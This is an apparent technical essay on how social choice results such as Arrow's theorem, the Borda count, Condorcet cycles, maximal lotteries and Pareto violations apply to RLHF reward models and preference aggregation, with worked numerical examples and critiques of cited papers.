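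One can go further and require only that strict preferences never form a cycle. According to *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020), this alone isn't enough to escape results like Arrow's, so the paper's proposed voting method, Split Cycle, also weakens IIA. Split Cycle discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. In the 30/45/25 profile, that is the 55% who prefer answer 1 to answer 2. Answer 2 still beats 3 and 3 still beats 1, but nothing beats 2, so 2 wins. Without answer 3, there would be no cycle and 1 would beat 2.

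### Two misreadings

A voting rule fails one of Arrow's conditions if it fails for a single profile, and it may still work well for most others. If 90% of users rank three answers 1, 2, 3, then majority rule and the Borda count both produce that ranking, however the other 10% rank them. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that all voting is arbitrary, although some people read it that way and Riker comes close to doing so in his case against populist democracy.

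Researchers can also measure how badly a rule violates Arrow's conditions. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) applied five voting rules to the ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections. They removed candidates one at a time and measured how much the ranking of the remaining candidates changed. A score of 0.9 means that, on average, removing a candidate changed the ranking by 10% as much as completely reversing it would. They also scored how well each result respected majority preferences. The Borda count scored best on both measures, ahead of plurality rule, two forms of approval voting and the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses for these elections. The results show that some rules violate Arrow's conditions much less than others in realistic cases. They don't prove that Scotland should switch to the Borda count, because voters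 might have filled in their ballots differently if they had expected it to be used.

The other misreading appears in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, which concludes from the theorem that there is "no unique voting rule" for training AI systems democratically. No rule meets Arrow's conditions, but this wording suggests that several do and that the difficulty is choosing between them. Whether a rule is unique depends on which conditions we replace Arrow's with. As Sana and colleagues note, the economist Eric Maskin has shown that we can use a weakened IIA to single out the Borda count.

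Mishra's version of the theorem also omits the full-domain condition. Without that condition the theorem is false, and majority rule on single-peaked preferences is a counterexample. Mishra's advice that developers disclose which voting rule they use is good regardless of the theorem, because different rules can pick different winners, as they did with the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example.

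## Does Arrow's theorem apply to models trained on human comparisons?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. Several annotators each have a consistent ranking of the same possible conversations with a chatbot, and the developer needs a rule that combines those rankings into one. The theorem implies that any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions makes one annotator a dictator. Mishra concludes that developers can't use RLHF while respecting democratic norms, which the paper equates with treating every annotator equally.

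Simple voting rules such as plurality rule and the Borda count treat all annotators equally. The theorem shows only that no rule can do this and also meet all of Arrow's other conditions.

The paper's example, the 30/45/25 profile, also seems to contain a slip. According to the text, plurality rule selects answer 1 and majority rule selects answer 2, but plurality rule selects answer 2, which 45% of users rank first. Majority rule in Condorcet's sense selects no answer, because the majority preferences form a cycle. If "majority rule" means instant runoff, answer 3 is eliminated, its supporters switch to answer 1, and answer 1 wins by 55% to 45%, so the paper appears to have swapped the two winners. This doesn't affect the argument, which requires only that the two rules disagree.

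### Do Arrow's assumptions fit RLHF?

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, says that Arrow's theorem results from two constraints that may not apply to AI systems: we can't compare different people's preferences, and we need to give people an incentive to be honest. The first point is right in principle, since a rule that uses scores on a common scale can escape the theorem, but an annotator who picks A over B doesn't provide a score. The second point is a mistake, because Arrow's proof holds even if everyone tells the truth.

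Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that Arrow's conditions "do not transfer directly" because Arrow's theorem is about rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF fits a continuous reward function to probabilities. This difference matters less than it seems to, because the rewards still rank the candidate answers to any one prompt, and the annotators supply only comparisons. If each annotator has a consistent ranking, training combines those rankings into one, as the voting rules Arrow studied do. Gârbacea still concludes that no way of combining conflicting preferences is value-neutral, which is probably true but much less precise than the theorem.

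Conitzer and colleagues accept the theorem and ask which condition to give up. They conclude that a rule based on rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only by weakening IIA. Ordinary RLHF already violates IIA.

To see this, suppose a developer has a fixed set of at least three candidate answers to one prompt and knows how every annotator compares every pair. The reward model can give each answer any number. We can then check Arrow's conditions:

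- The full domain condition holds, because training can use whatever comparisons the annotators make. One complication is that if an answer wins every comparison, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, so the developer has to cap the rewards in some way.
- The ranking is always complete and transitive, because rewards are numbers. This is true even if the majority preferences form a cycle.
- The Pareto principle holds in this idealised setting, although it can fail when the reward model is less flexible.
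- Nobody is a dictator if all annotators supply the same number of comparisons, since the developer pools them.

By Arrow's theorem, IIA has to fail.

### Bradley–Terry training as a Borda count

In this idealised setting, Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers exactly as the Borda count does. *Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), pointed this out for RLHF. The key equation had already appeared in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

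Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Define an answer's Borda score as the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. If the reward model underestimates how often an answer wins, raising that answer's reward improves the fit. If the model overestimates it, lowering the reward improves the fit. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates are therefore equal:

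$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right]$$

Here z is the randomly drawn candidate. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

The table adds the fitted rewards to the earlier Borda example, in which the 45% group moves answer 3 from second place to last. Only differences between rewards matter, so answer 1's reward is set to 0 in both cases.

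| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points per 100 users, before | 85 | 120 | 95 |
| Fitted reward, before | 0 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Borda points per 100 users, after | 130 | 120 | 50 |
| Fitted reward, after | 0 | −0.15 | −1.17 |

Answer 2 has a higher reward than answer 1 before the change and a lower one afterwards, although 55% of users prefer answer 1 to answer 2 in both cases. Before the change, the fitted model predicts that 62% prefer answer 2.

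Further training can turn small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. Suppose the original language model gives answers 1 and 2 equally often, and training multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of ten times its reward. The trained model gives answer 2 more than 100 times as often as answer 1 before the change, but gives answer 1 about four times as often as answer 2 after it.

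Some developers first replace the annotators' judgments on each pair with the majority judgment. Halpern and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The Copeland rule also violates IIA. Before the change, each answer wins one contest, so all three tie. Afterwards, answer 1 wins two and answer 2 wins one, so answer 1 ranks above answer 2.

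### Is the violation harmful?

The usual reason for wanting IIA is to prevent spoilers. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio. Another 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality rule even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

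Maskin argues that a weaker version of IIA is enough to prevent this. The Borda count satisfies the weaker version, while plurality rule and instant runoff still fail it. It lets a rule treat the number of options a person ranks between two others as evidence of how strongly that person prefers one to the other.

Maskin's argument for treating this as evidence starts with an observer who has no prior information that distinguishes options A, B and C, and so considers every assignment of utility levels to them equally likely. Someone prefers A to B and has a different level of utility for each of the three options. If C ranks between A and B, the gap between A and B runs from the highest level to the lowest. If C ranks last, the gap runs only from the highest to the middle. On average, the observer therefore expects a larger gap when C is in between.

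Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that has a full domain, satisfies the weaker IIA, treats all voters and options alike, and meets two mild consistency conditions. The proof assumes a continuum of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by also requiring that small changes in preferences not have too large an effect. The weaker IIA alone doesn't single out the Borda count, and Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studies other rules that satisfy it. A simple one is a Borda count in which one person's ballot counts twice.

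This defence of the Borda count is good in general but weaker for language models. A developer can read the candidate answers and see that some are nearly the same, so it is hard to justify assuming that the observer doesn't know this. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and how many end up in the training data depends largely on chance in sampling.

In the original 30/45/25 profile, suppose the model produces three versions of answer 1, and users choose between those versions at random. For every 100 users, answer 3 gets 235 points, answer 2 gets 210, and each version of answer 1 gets 185, so answer 3 has overtaken answer 2. The 25% who rank the answers 3, 1, 2 now have three answers between 3 and 2 instead of one. By Maskin's reasoning, they probably care more about the difference between 3 and 2 than before, but the only change is that the model produced extra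 versions of answer 1.

Halpern and colleagues describe a partial fix, a version of Bradley–Terry training that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. This keeps the rewards stable when near-copies are added, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity. A poor measure could treat "Yes, you should" and "No, you shouldn't" as near-copies because their wording is similar.

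People have also long disagreed about whether the Borda count picks good winners. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This seems desirable in a chatbot with millions of users, but critics say it rewards bland answers.

### How common are cycles?

A reward model that followed the majority on every pair of answers would satisfy IIA. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, such a model exists if and only if majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that a cycle is almost certain when there are enough answers, and conclude that reward-based methods such as RLHF can't fully capture human preferences.

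Liu and colleagues' simplest model is impartial culture, in which each annotator independently picks a ranking and all rankings are equally likely. With three annotators and three answers, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or one in 18. We can split 100 answers into 33 separate groups of three, with one left over. The chance that none of these groups contains a cycle is (17/18)<sup>33</sup>, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 85%. With 300 answers, it is at least about 99.7%. They prove that, for three or more annotators, the chance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

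They extend this to the Luce model, in which some answers are more popular than others. Each answer has a weight, and annotators rank answers from the top down, choosing each next answer with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, so even the worst answer has a reasonable chance of beating the best.

The result is about a growing number of answers, although Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe it as being about a growing number of annotators. Adding annotators can make cycles less likely rather than more. In the Luce model, a random annotator prefers A to B with a probability equal to A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If the set of answers is fixed and all the weights differ, then with enough annotators the majority will almost certainly favour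 the heavier answer in every pair, which rules out cycles.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other by a majority, becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. A single cycle among 100 answers might not matter much, because there are 161,700 ways to choose three of them and the cycle could be among answers that nobody would want a chatbot to give. But when there is no Condorcet winner, cycles affect the best answers too, and this is likely at least when there are few annotators and many answers.

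None of this shows how often real people's preferences form cycles. Liu and colleagues simulated populations ranking three answers, with every way of dividing people among the six possible rankings equally likely, and found cycles in about 6% of cases. In real populations, people who share a religion or a profession tend to agree with each other, which could make cycles rarer or more common than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in real data, but one example doesn't show how often they occur. Measuring the rate for chatbot answers would require many people to compare the same three answers, whereas RLHF datasets usually contain only a small fraction of the possible comparisons.

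### Can a less detailed reward model avoid the problem?

A reward model usually turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the reward from that list, so two answers with the same embedding must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues use this to divide a reward model's avoidable error into error from details that the embedding leaves out and error from preferences that no single reward function can represent.

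The second kind of error arises because differences in reward around any loop must add up to zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first to the second. In the 30/45/25 profile, the required differences are 0.20 for answer 1 over 2, 1.10 for 2 over 3, and 0.85 for 3 over 1. They add up to 2.15, so no set of rewards can fit all three.

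As an embedding becomes more detailed, the first kind of error shrinks. Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the second kind grows, because the model can now distinguish answers that form cycles. They conclude that the most detailed embedding may not be the best.

That conclusion doesn't follow from cycles alone. In Dong and colleagues' own example, three answers form a cycle in which a two-thirds majority holds each preference. An embedding that can't tell two of the answers apart hides the cycle, and one that distinguishes all three exposes it. But with either embedding, the best the model can do is give all three answers the same reward, so the total error is the same and only its explanation changes. A reward model that is free to use extra detail can also ignore it, so added detail never worsens its best possible fit. Dong and colleagues did find that embeddings of intermediate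 size often had the lowest total error on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, but something other than cycles alone must explain this, such as limited data or restrictions on the rewards.

### Maximal lotteries

In a cycle, every answer loses to some other answer. A lottery, meaning a random mixture of answers, can avoid this. Suppose we draw one answer from each of two lotteries and ask a random user which they prefer. A *maximal lottery* wins at least as often as it loses against every other lottery. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

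For the 30/45/25 profile, the maximal lottery gives answer 1 with probability 50%, answer 2 with 40% and answer 3 with 10%. Answer 2 loses to answer 1 by 10 percentage points and answer 3 beats answer 1 by 40, so the lottery's average margin against an opponent that always gives answer 1 is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.1 × 40 = 0. Its average margins against answers 2 and 3 are also zero. Every other lottery is a mixture of these three answers, so none can beat it on average. The Borda count ranks answer 1 last, even though it is the lottery's most likely answer.

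Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, has the same goal. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, without first giving each answer a reward. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that people prefer to those of a competing chatbot, often a version of itself. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the ideal result matches the maximal lotteries that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. In practice, developers also penalize the chatbot for moving too far from the original model, which changes the result.

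*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), compared RLHF with a method based on maximal lotteries in a simulation where preferences among red, green and blue formed a cycle. The maximal-lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time. The model trained with RLHF ended up always giving the same colour, and chance determined which one.

Halpern and colleagues report another argument for these lotteries. Suppose each annotator's reward for an answer is between 0 and 1, and annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how reliably they pick the answer they prefer. Comparisons don't fully reveal how strongly people feel, so any rule may pick a policy with a lower average reward than the best one. When η is large, the best policy's average reward is at most about η/2 times that of the maximal lottery. No rule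 that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a better ratio. For the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

### Do lotteries protect minorities?

Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it can give several different answers where RLHF tends to settle on one. But they also prove that, without ties, it mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner, so minorities benefit only if the majority preferences form a cycle. If there are only two answers and 55% of users prefer the first, the ideal policy always gives the first, and the other 45% never get the answer they prefer, just as under majority rule.

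An alternative goal is "preference matching", where the chatbot's probability of giving each answer reflects how many people prefer it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) considers a broad family of methods that, like Nash learning, train a chatbot through a game in which the score for each comparison depends on how many people prefer one answer to the other. It proves that no smooth scoring formula achieves exact preference matching in general. It also shows that these methods may stop respecting majority preferences if the model that predicts people's choices is inconsistent. For example, the predicted chances that people prefer A to B and B to A should add up to 1, but several models in current use don't guarantee this. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a different rule that aims to give groups influence in proportion to their size.

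Paraphrases can affect maximal lotteries too. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer don't change the lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are. If 51% of users prefer a paraphrase to the original answer, and a majority prefers each of them to every other answer, the lottery picks the paraphrase every time. This change is harmless, since users get almost the same answer as before.

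### A way out of Arrow's theorem, for some preferences

Arrow suggested in 1951 that considering lotteries, or probability distributions over options, might resolve the paradox. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) show that it can. Suppose there are at least five answers, people can rank them in any way, the options include every lottery over the answers, and the collective preferences don't have to be transitive. Then exactly one rule satisfies the Pareto principle and IIA and treats everyone equally. It ranks one lottery above another if a random person is more likely to prefer the answer drawn from the first. The lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries.

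IIA in this theorem applies to the collective *preference* between two answers, so a change in their probabilities does not by itself violate it. When the 45% group moves answer 3 to last place, answer 3 no longer beats answer 1, which becomes a Condorcet winner. The probability of answer 1 rises from 50% to 100%, and that of answer 2 falls from 40% to zero, but the collective preference favours answer 1 over answer 2 both before and after.

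*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting system that satisfies Arrow's axioms. It omits that Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and restrict people's preferences over lotteries. Each person must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better answer, no matter how much better it is. Such a person would give up a decent answer for a 60% chance of a slightly better one and a 40% chance of instructions that could kill them. Most people would probably refuse that trade. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people's choices fit this restriction, but that is weak support for assuming it when some answers could be disastrous.

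The impossibility returns if people judge lotteries by their expected utility. Brandl and Brandt prove that when individual and collective preferences both follow expected utility, Arrow's conditions and equal treatment are compatible only if each person divides the answers into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. In that case, if there are at least four answers, the only rule that meets these requirements is approval voting, which ranks answers by how many people accept them.

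If people judge lotteries by expected utility, a maximal lottery can be worse for everyone than an available answer. Suppose we add an answer 4 to the 30/45/25 profile, and every group ranks it third out of four. Everyone scores their first choice at 100, their second at 95, answer 4 at 90 and their last choice at 0.

| Group | Ranking | Expected score from the maximal lottery | Score for answer 4 |
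|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 88 | 90 |
| 45% | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 49.5 | 90 |
| 25% | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 57.5 | 90 |

A majority prefers each of the other answers to answer 4, so the maximal lottery never picks it and still picks answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Yet all three groups would rather have answer 4 for certain than the lottery. The lottery therefore violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which applies the Pareto principle to people's expected utilities. Comparisons between single answers can't reveal this problem, because they don't show that everyone likes answer 4 almost as much as their favourite.

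## Do reward models respect preferences that everyone shares?

If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, a reward model should give A the higher reward. This requirement is called the Pareto principle. Bradley–Terry training satisfies it in the idealised setting where the developer knows every comparison and the model can give each answer any reward. In that setting, the training matches the Borda count.

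But a real reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from the answers' features and can't set each one independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this restriction can make Bradley–Terry training rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A.

### Preferences as directions

Ge and colleagues call their model linear social choice. Each answer is a point in a space of features, and its reward is a weighted sum of those features. With two features, the reward of an answer at (x₁, x₂) is

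$$r(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2.$$

The weights (θ₁, θ₂) form a direction, and answers further along it get higher rewards. Each annotator also has a direction, which determines how they rank the answers.

A linear reward with too few features can produce only some rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight reverses it, so the other four orders are impossible. With d features, a linear reward can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 answers, except in special cases such as when three of the answers lie on a straight line in feature space.

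The linear social choice model resembles a real reward model, whose final layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an answer's embedding. However, linear social choice holds the embedding fixed, while developers often train it along with the final layer. It also assumes that people's preferences are linear in the same features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is a case of linear social choice whenever people's utilities have this linear form, but real utilities may not have it.

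### The counterexample

Suppose the two features are length and politeness, measured relative to answer C, which puts C at (0, 0). Answer A is at (2, 1) and answer B is at (1, 1), so both are longer and more polite than C.

Two-thirds of annotators have preferences in the direction (1, 1), meaning they like length and politeness equally, and they rank the answers A, B, C. The other third have preferences in the direction (−1, 0), meaning they want short answers and don't care about politeness, and they rank the answers C, B, A.

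The two groups disagree about every pair, and Bradley–Terry training gives all the weight to length, so the fitted direction is exactly (1, 0). Any majority short of 100% would give the same direction. The fitted model predicts that 61% of people prefer B to C and 72% prefer A to C, when the true figure is 67% for both. A and B are equally polite, so more weight on politeness would raise both predictions by a similar amount. That would improve the first prediction and worsen the second. At the fitted weights these effects cancel out, so training leaves the weight on politeness at zero.

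Each answer now gets a near-copy. The copies of A and B are very slightly shorter than the originals. The copy of C, C′, is at (−0.01, 0.02), so it is slightly shorter and slightly more polite than C. The minority prefers C′ to C because it is shorter. The majority also prefers C′, because the gain in politeness is twice the loss in length.

| Answer | Position | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
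|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

With all six answers, the fitted weights are about 0.46 for length and 0.02 for politeness. C′ therefore gets a lower reward than C, although everyone prefers C′. Collecting more comparisons of these answers wouldn't help, since the calculation already assumes the developer knows everyone's full ranking.

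The theorem covers many training methods besides Bradley–Terry. For each person who prefers A to B, such a method adds a penalty ℓ(r(B) − r(A)), then picks the weights with the smallest total penalty. In Bradley–Terry training, ℓ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). Ge and colleagues prove that if ℓ can fall below its value at zero, and is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing, the method violates the Pareto principle for some set of answers and annotators. The printed proof puts C′ where the majority would actually prefer C. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains a correctable error.

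C and C′ differ only slightly, and the gap between their rewards is also tiny. If further training multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of ten times its reward, C's probability rises by only about 4% relative to that of C′. If the copies were ten times as far from the originals, the fitted reward would rank C′ above C.

New answers are a bigger problem. Suppose the chatbot produces an answer at (−1, 2), which differs from C in the same direction as C′ but 100 times as far. Both groups prefer it to C by a wide margin, yet its reward is about 0.41 lower. The same further training would cut its probability relative to C by a factor of about 60. The reward model has learned that longer is better but almost nothing about politeness, which most people want and nobody objects to.

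### Why disagreement elsewhere matters

If all annotators agreed about every pair, training could keep improving the fit by increasing the rewards in the direction they agree on. Disagreement prevents this. When two-thirds of people prefer A to B, the best-fitting reward gap for that pair is ln 2, or about 0.69, and a larger gap makes the fit worse. In the six-answer example, the groups disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs, which stops the weights from growing.

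Hollender and Kraiczy, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this limit to a budget. Training has to divide a limited amount of weight between the features, and it uses most of it on comparisons that are common or between answers that are far apart. C and C′ are so close together that ranking them in the wrong order barely affects the fit.

They show that the limit can cause the problem even with only one annotator. Suppose the annotator's direction is (0.5, 1), and the answers are at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator ranks (1, 0) first and (−0.01, 0.01) second. A reward with weights (0.5, 1) would match this ranking. But if the weight vector must have length 1, Bradley–Terry training picks a direction very close to (1, 0), because that makes the reward gap between (1, 0) and the other two answers as large as possible. The resulting reward ranks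 (−0.01, 0.01) last.

### Linear rewards can obey the Pareto principle

Unlike Arrow's theorem, which rules out every possible rule, the theorem of Ge and colleagues rules out only one way of choosing a reward, and other ways work within the same linear model.

One way to preserve unanimous preferences is to add up the annotators' directions. If everyone prefers A to B, then A scores higher than B along each person's direction, so it also scores higher along the sum. In the example, two-thirds of (1, 1) plus one-third of (−1, 0) is (1/3, 2/3). This direction gives both C′ and the new answer at (−1, 2) a higher reward than C. The developer can weight people differently, since any positive weights preserve unanimous preferences. But the developer can't read anyone's direction directly from comparisons, and so has to estimate one for each annotator. RLHF usually pools the comparisons instead.

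Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. At least one exists, because each annotator's own ranking qualifies. Among the answers that can come first in such a ranking, the rule picks the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. It then fills each later place in the same way. The rule needs only the majority preference on each pair and a list of the unanimous preferences, not everyone's complete ranking.

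A rule that chooses a linear reward from majority verdicts alone can't always respect unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues prove this with nine answers that have four features. Eight of them are one unit from the origin, one in each direction along each axis, and the ninth, S, is at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). No linear reward can put S first, because its reward is at most four-fifths of the largest weight (ignoring signs), and one of the other eight gets a reward equal to that weight. But for each of the eight, Ge and colleagues find five annotators who all prefer S to that answer, and the majority verdicts are identical in every case. A rule that uses only those verdicts can't distinguish the cases, so whatever ranking it produces violates a unanimous preference in at least one of them.

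### Should the majority's ranking always win?

The same theorem shows that training can violate *pairwise majority consistency*. This condition requires the rule to choose the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences contain no cycles and some reward in the permitted class can produce that ranking. Training violates it in the six-answer example because the fitted reward doesn't match the ranking that two-thirds of annotators share.

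Bradley–Terry training can violate pairwise majority consistency even when it can give every answer any reward, but this failure is less worrying than the violation of the Pareto principle. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers 1, 2, 3 and 45% rank them 2, 3, 1. The majority's ranking is 1, 2, 3, but for every 100 people the Borda count gives 145 points to answer 2 and 110 to answer 1. Answer 2 is nobody's last choice, while 45% of people rank answer 1 last, so choosing answer 2 seems at least as reasonable as choosing answer 1.

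Hollender and Kraiczy also question whether the condition is desirable. If a group's share rises from 49% to 51%, a rule that satisfies the condition may have to switch from the other group's ranking to theirs. A developer might prefer a compromise between the two rankings. Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality satisfies the condition, so it adopts the majority's ranking in the length and politeness example.

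Dong and colleagues report a proof that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency if each comparison has only one annotator. That annotator is the entire "majority" for the pair, so the data can't contain any disagreement about it. Disagreement may still appear across pairs. For example, one annotator might pick the longer answer to one question and another the shorter answer to a similar question. A reward model that must score length the same way both times can't fit both choices.

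### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing the linear reward model with a nonlinear one doesn't always solve the problem. They first allow the reward to be any polynomial of the features up to some fixed degree, including terms such as x₁² or x₁x₂. For every degree, they construct answers for which training violates both the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency. The construction uses only two features and three annotators. Two annotators care only about getting more of the first feature, and the third cares only about getting more of the second.

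Hollender and Kraiczy's construction starts with two answers at the same point. They calculate which rewards would best fit the comparisons if each point could have any reward, then position the other answers so that a simple reward, −x₁ − x₂, produces exactly those values. They include enough answers that no other polynomial of the permitted degree does so, which takes eight answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Finally, they slightly increase both features of one of the two coinciding answers. Every annotator now prefers it to the other, but the fitted reward stays close to −x₁ − x₂ and ranks it lower.

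A similar result holds for a small neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For any fixed width of at least two units, training can violate the Pareto principle under some limit on the size of the parameters. The proof again uses two features and three annotators, but it needs many more answers, and the number grows roughly as the cube of the width.

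In both theorems, the size of the reward model is fixed before the answers that cause the violation are chosen. If the answers were fixed first, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each of them any reward, and the violation would disappear. A wide enough network could do the same if its parameters could be large enough. The theorems therefore don't show that there are unanimous preferences no reward model can respect. They are still relevant to real systems, because a reward model has a fixed size and a chatbot can produce far more answers than the reward model has parameters.

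Today's reward models are much deeper than the networks in the proof. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to networks of any fixed depth and width, and to transformers, the type of network that language models use. Even if they are right, the proofs rely on answers in carefully chosen positions, and real answers may rarely fall in such positions.

### Better-balanced comparisons

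Hollender and Kraiczy also describe data that would prevent the problem. They return to linear rewards and represent each comparison by the difference between the two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. If the comparisons cover all directions equally and have the same length, training always obeys the Pareto principle, provided that at least two annotators' rewards have different directions. The result covers every possible pair of answers, including those that nobody compared.

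The proof uses the symmetry of the data. When no direction is special, how well a reward of a given size fits an annotator's comparisons depends only on the angle between the reward's direction and the annotator's, and a smaller angle gives a better fit. If the reward gets some unanimous preference wrong, we can turn it closer to every annotator's direction at once. This improves the fit for all of them, so the original reward can't have been the best fit.

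A reward model can violate a preference that everyone shares even when the comparisons cover all directions equally, if their lengths vary. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which comparisons are slightly longer in some directions than in others. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when the lengths are equal.

The developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before training. In the length and politeness example, this would be enough to rank C′ above C. It wouldn't be enough if the comparisons that people disagree about outnumbered the unanimous one by, say, 1,000 to one.

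Covering all directions equally is much harder. Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and many directions may not match any difference between two sensible answers. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving some comparisons more weight or collecting extra ones where coverage is poor, but they don't say how many extra comparisons would be needed.

### How common are these violations?

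The best available figures come from Nasipuri and colleagues. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a political or social question. They turned the statements into 768-dimensional embeddings and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to 500 questions at a time.

The fitted reward reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences. The reported percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so the 2.2% represents roughly 17 reversals among 750 unanimous pairs. The reward reversed unanimous preferences more often when the embeddings were compressed. In a smaller experiment with 100 questions, it reversed 5.7% of them with 100 dimensions and 14.9% with 25, as we would expect if the reversals come from having too few features.

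Nasipuri and colleagues also tested an alternative to Bradley–Terry training. It adds a small correction to the linear formula for each answer's reward, choosing the smallest corrections that satisfy every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. Such corrections always exist, but a new answer has none, so only the linear part is useful in practice. One version of the method also penalizes the linear part for preferences it gets wrong without the corrections. With the full embeddings, this version's linear part reversed only 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of other majority preferences. With compressed embeddings, however, it reversed more unanimous preferences than Bradley–Terry training did in five of eight settings. Its main advantage over Bradley–Terry training was on majority preferences.

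These figures are only a rough guide to real reward models. Nasipuri and colleagues used a fixed embedding and limited the size of each weight, which could itself cause violations. They also counted reversals among the comparisons used for fitting. A reward model can be wrong about new answers for simpler reasons, such as too little data, and those mistakes would not be evidence for the theorem. Researchers could estimate how often large reward models reverse unanimous preferences by counting the reversals in the models' own training data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) took a related approach, sorting comparisons by how much annotators agreed and then measuring how strongly reward models with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters favoured one answer.

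Unanimity is also much rarer in large groups than in groups of five. If each of 1,000 annotators independently has a 99% chance of preferring A to B, the chance that they all do is about 0.004%, so the Pareto principle would hardly ever apply. But the problem doesn't depend on perfect agreement. If 1% of annotators preferred C to C′, the fitted weights would barely change, and the reward model would still rank C above C′, even though the other 99% prefer C′.

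Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the Pareto principle matters more when a developer trains on a few written principles. We can treat each principle as a voter that compares answers by, for example, helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Three principles will often agree, and a reward model would then violate the Pareto principle if it gave one answer a higher reward than another that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

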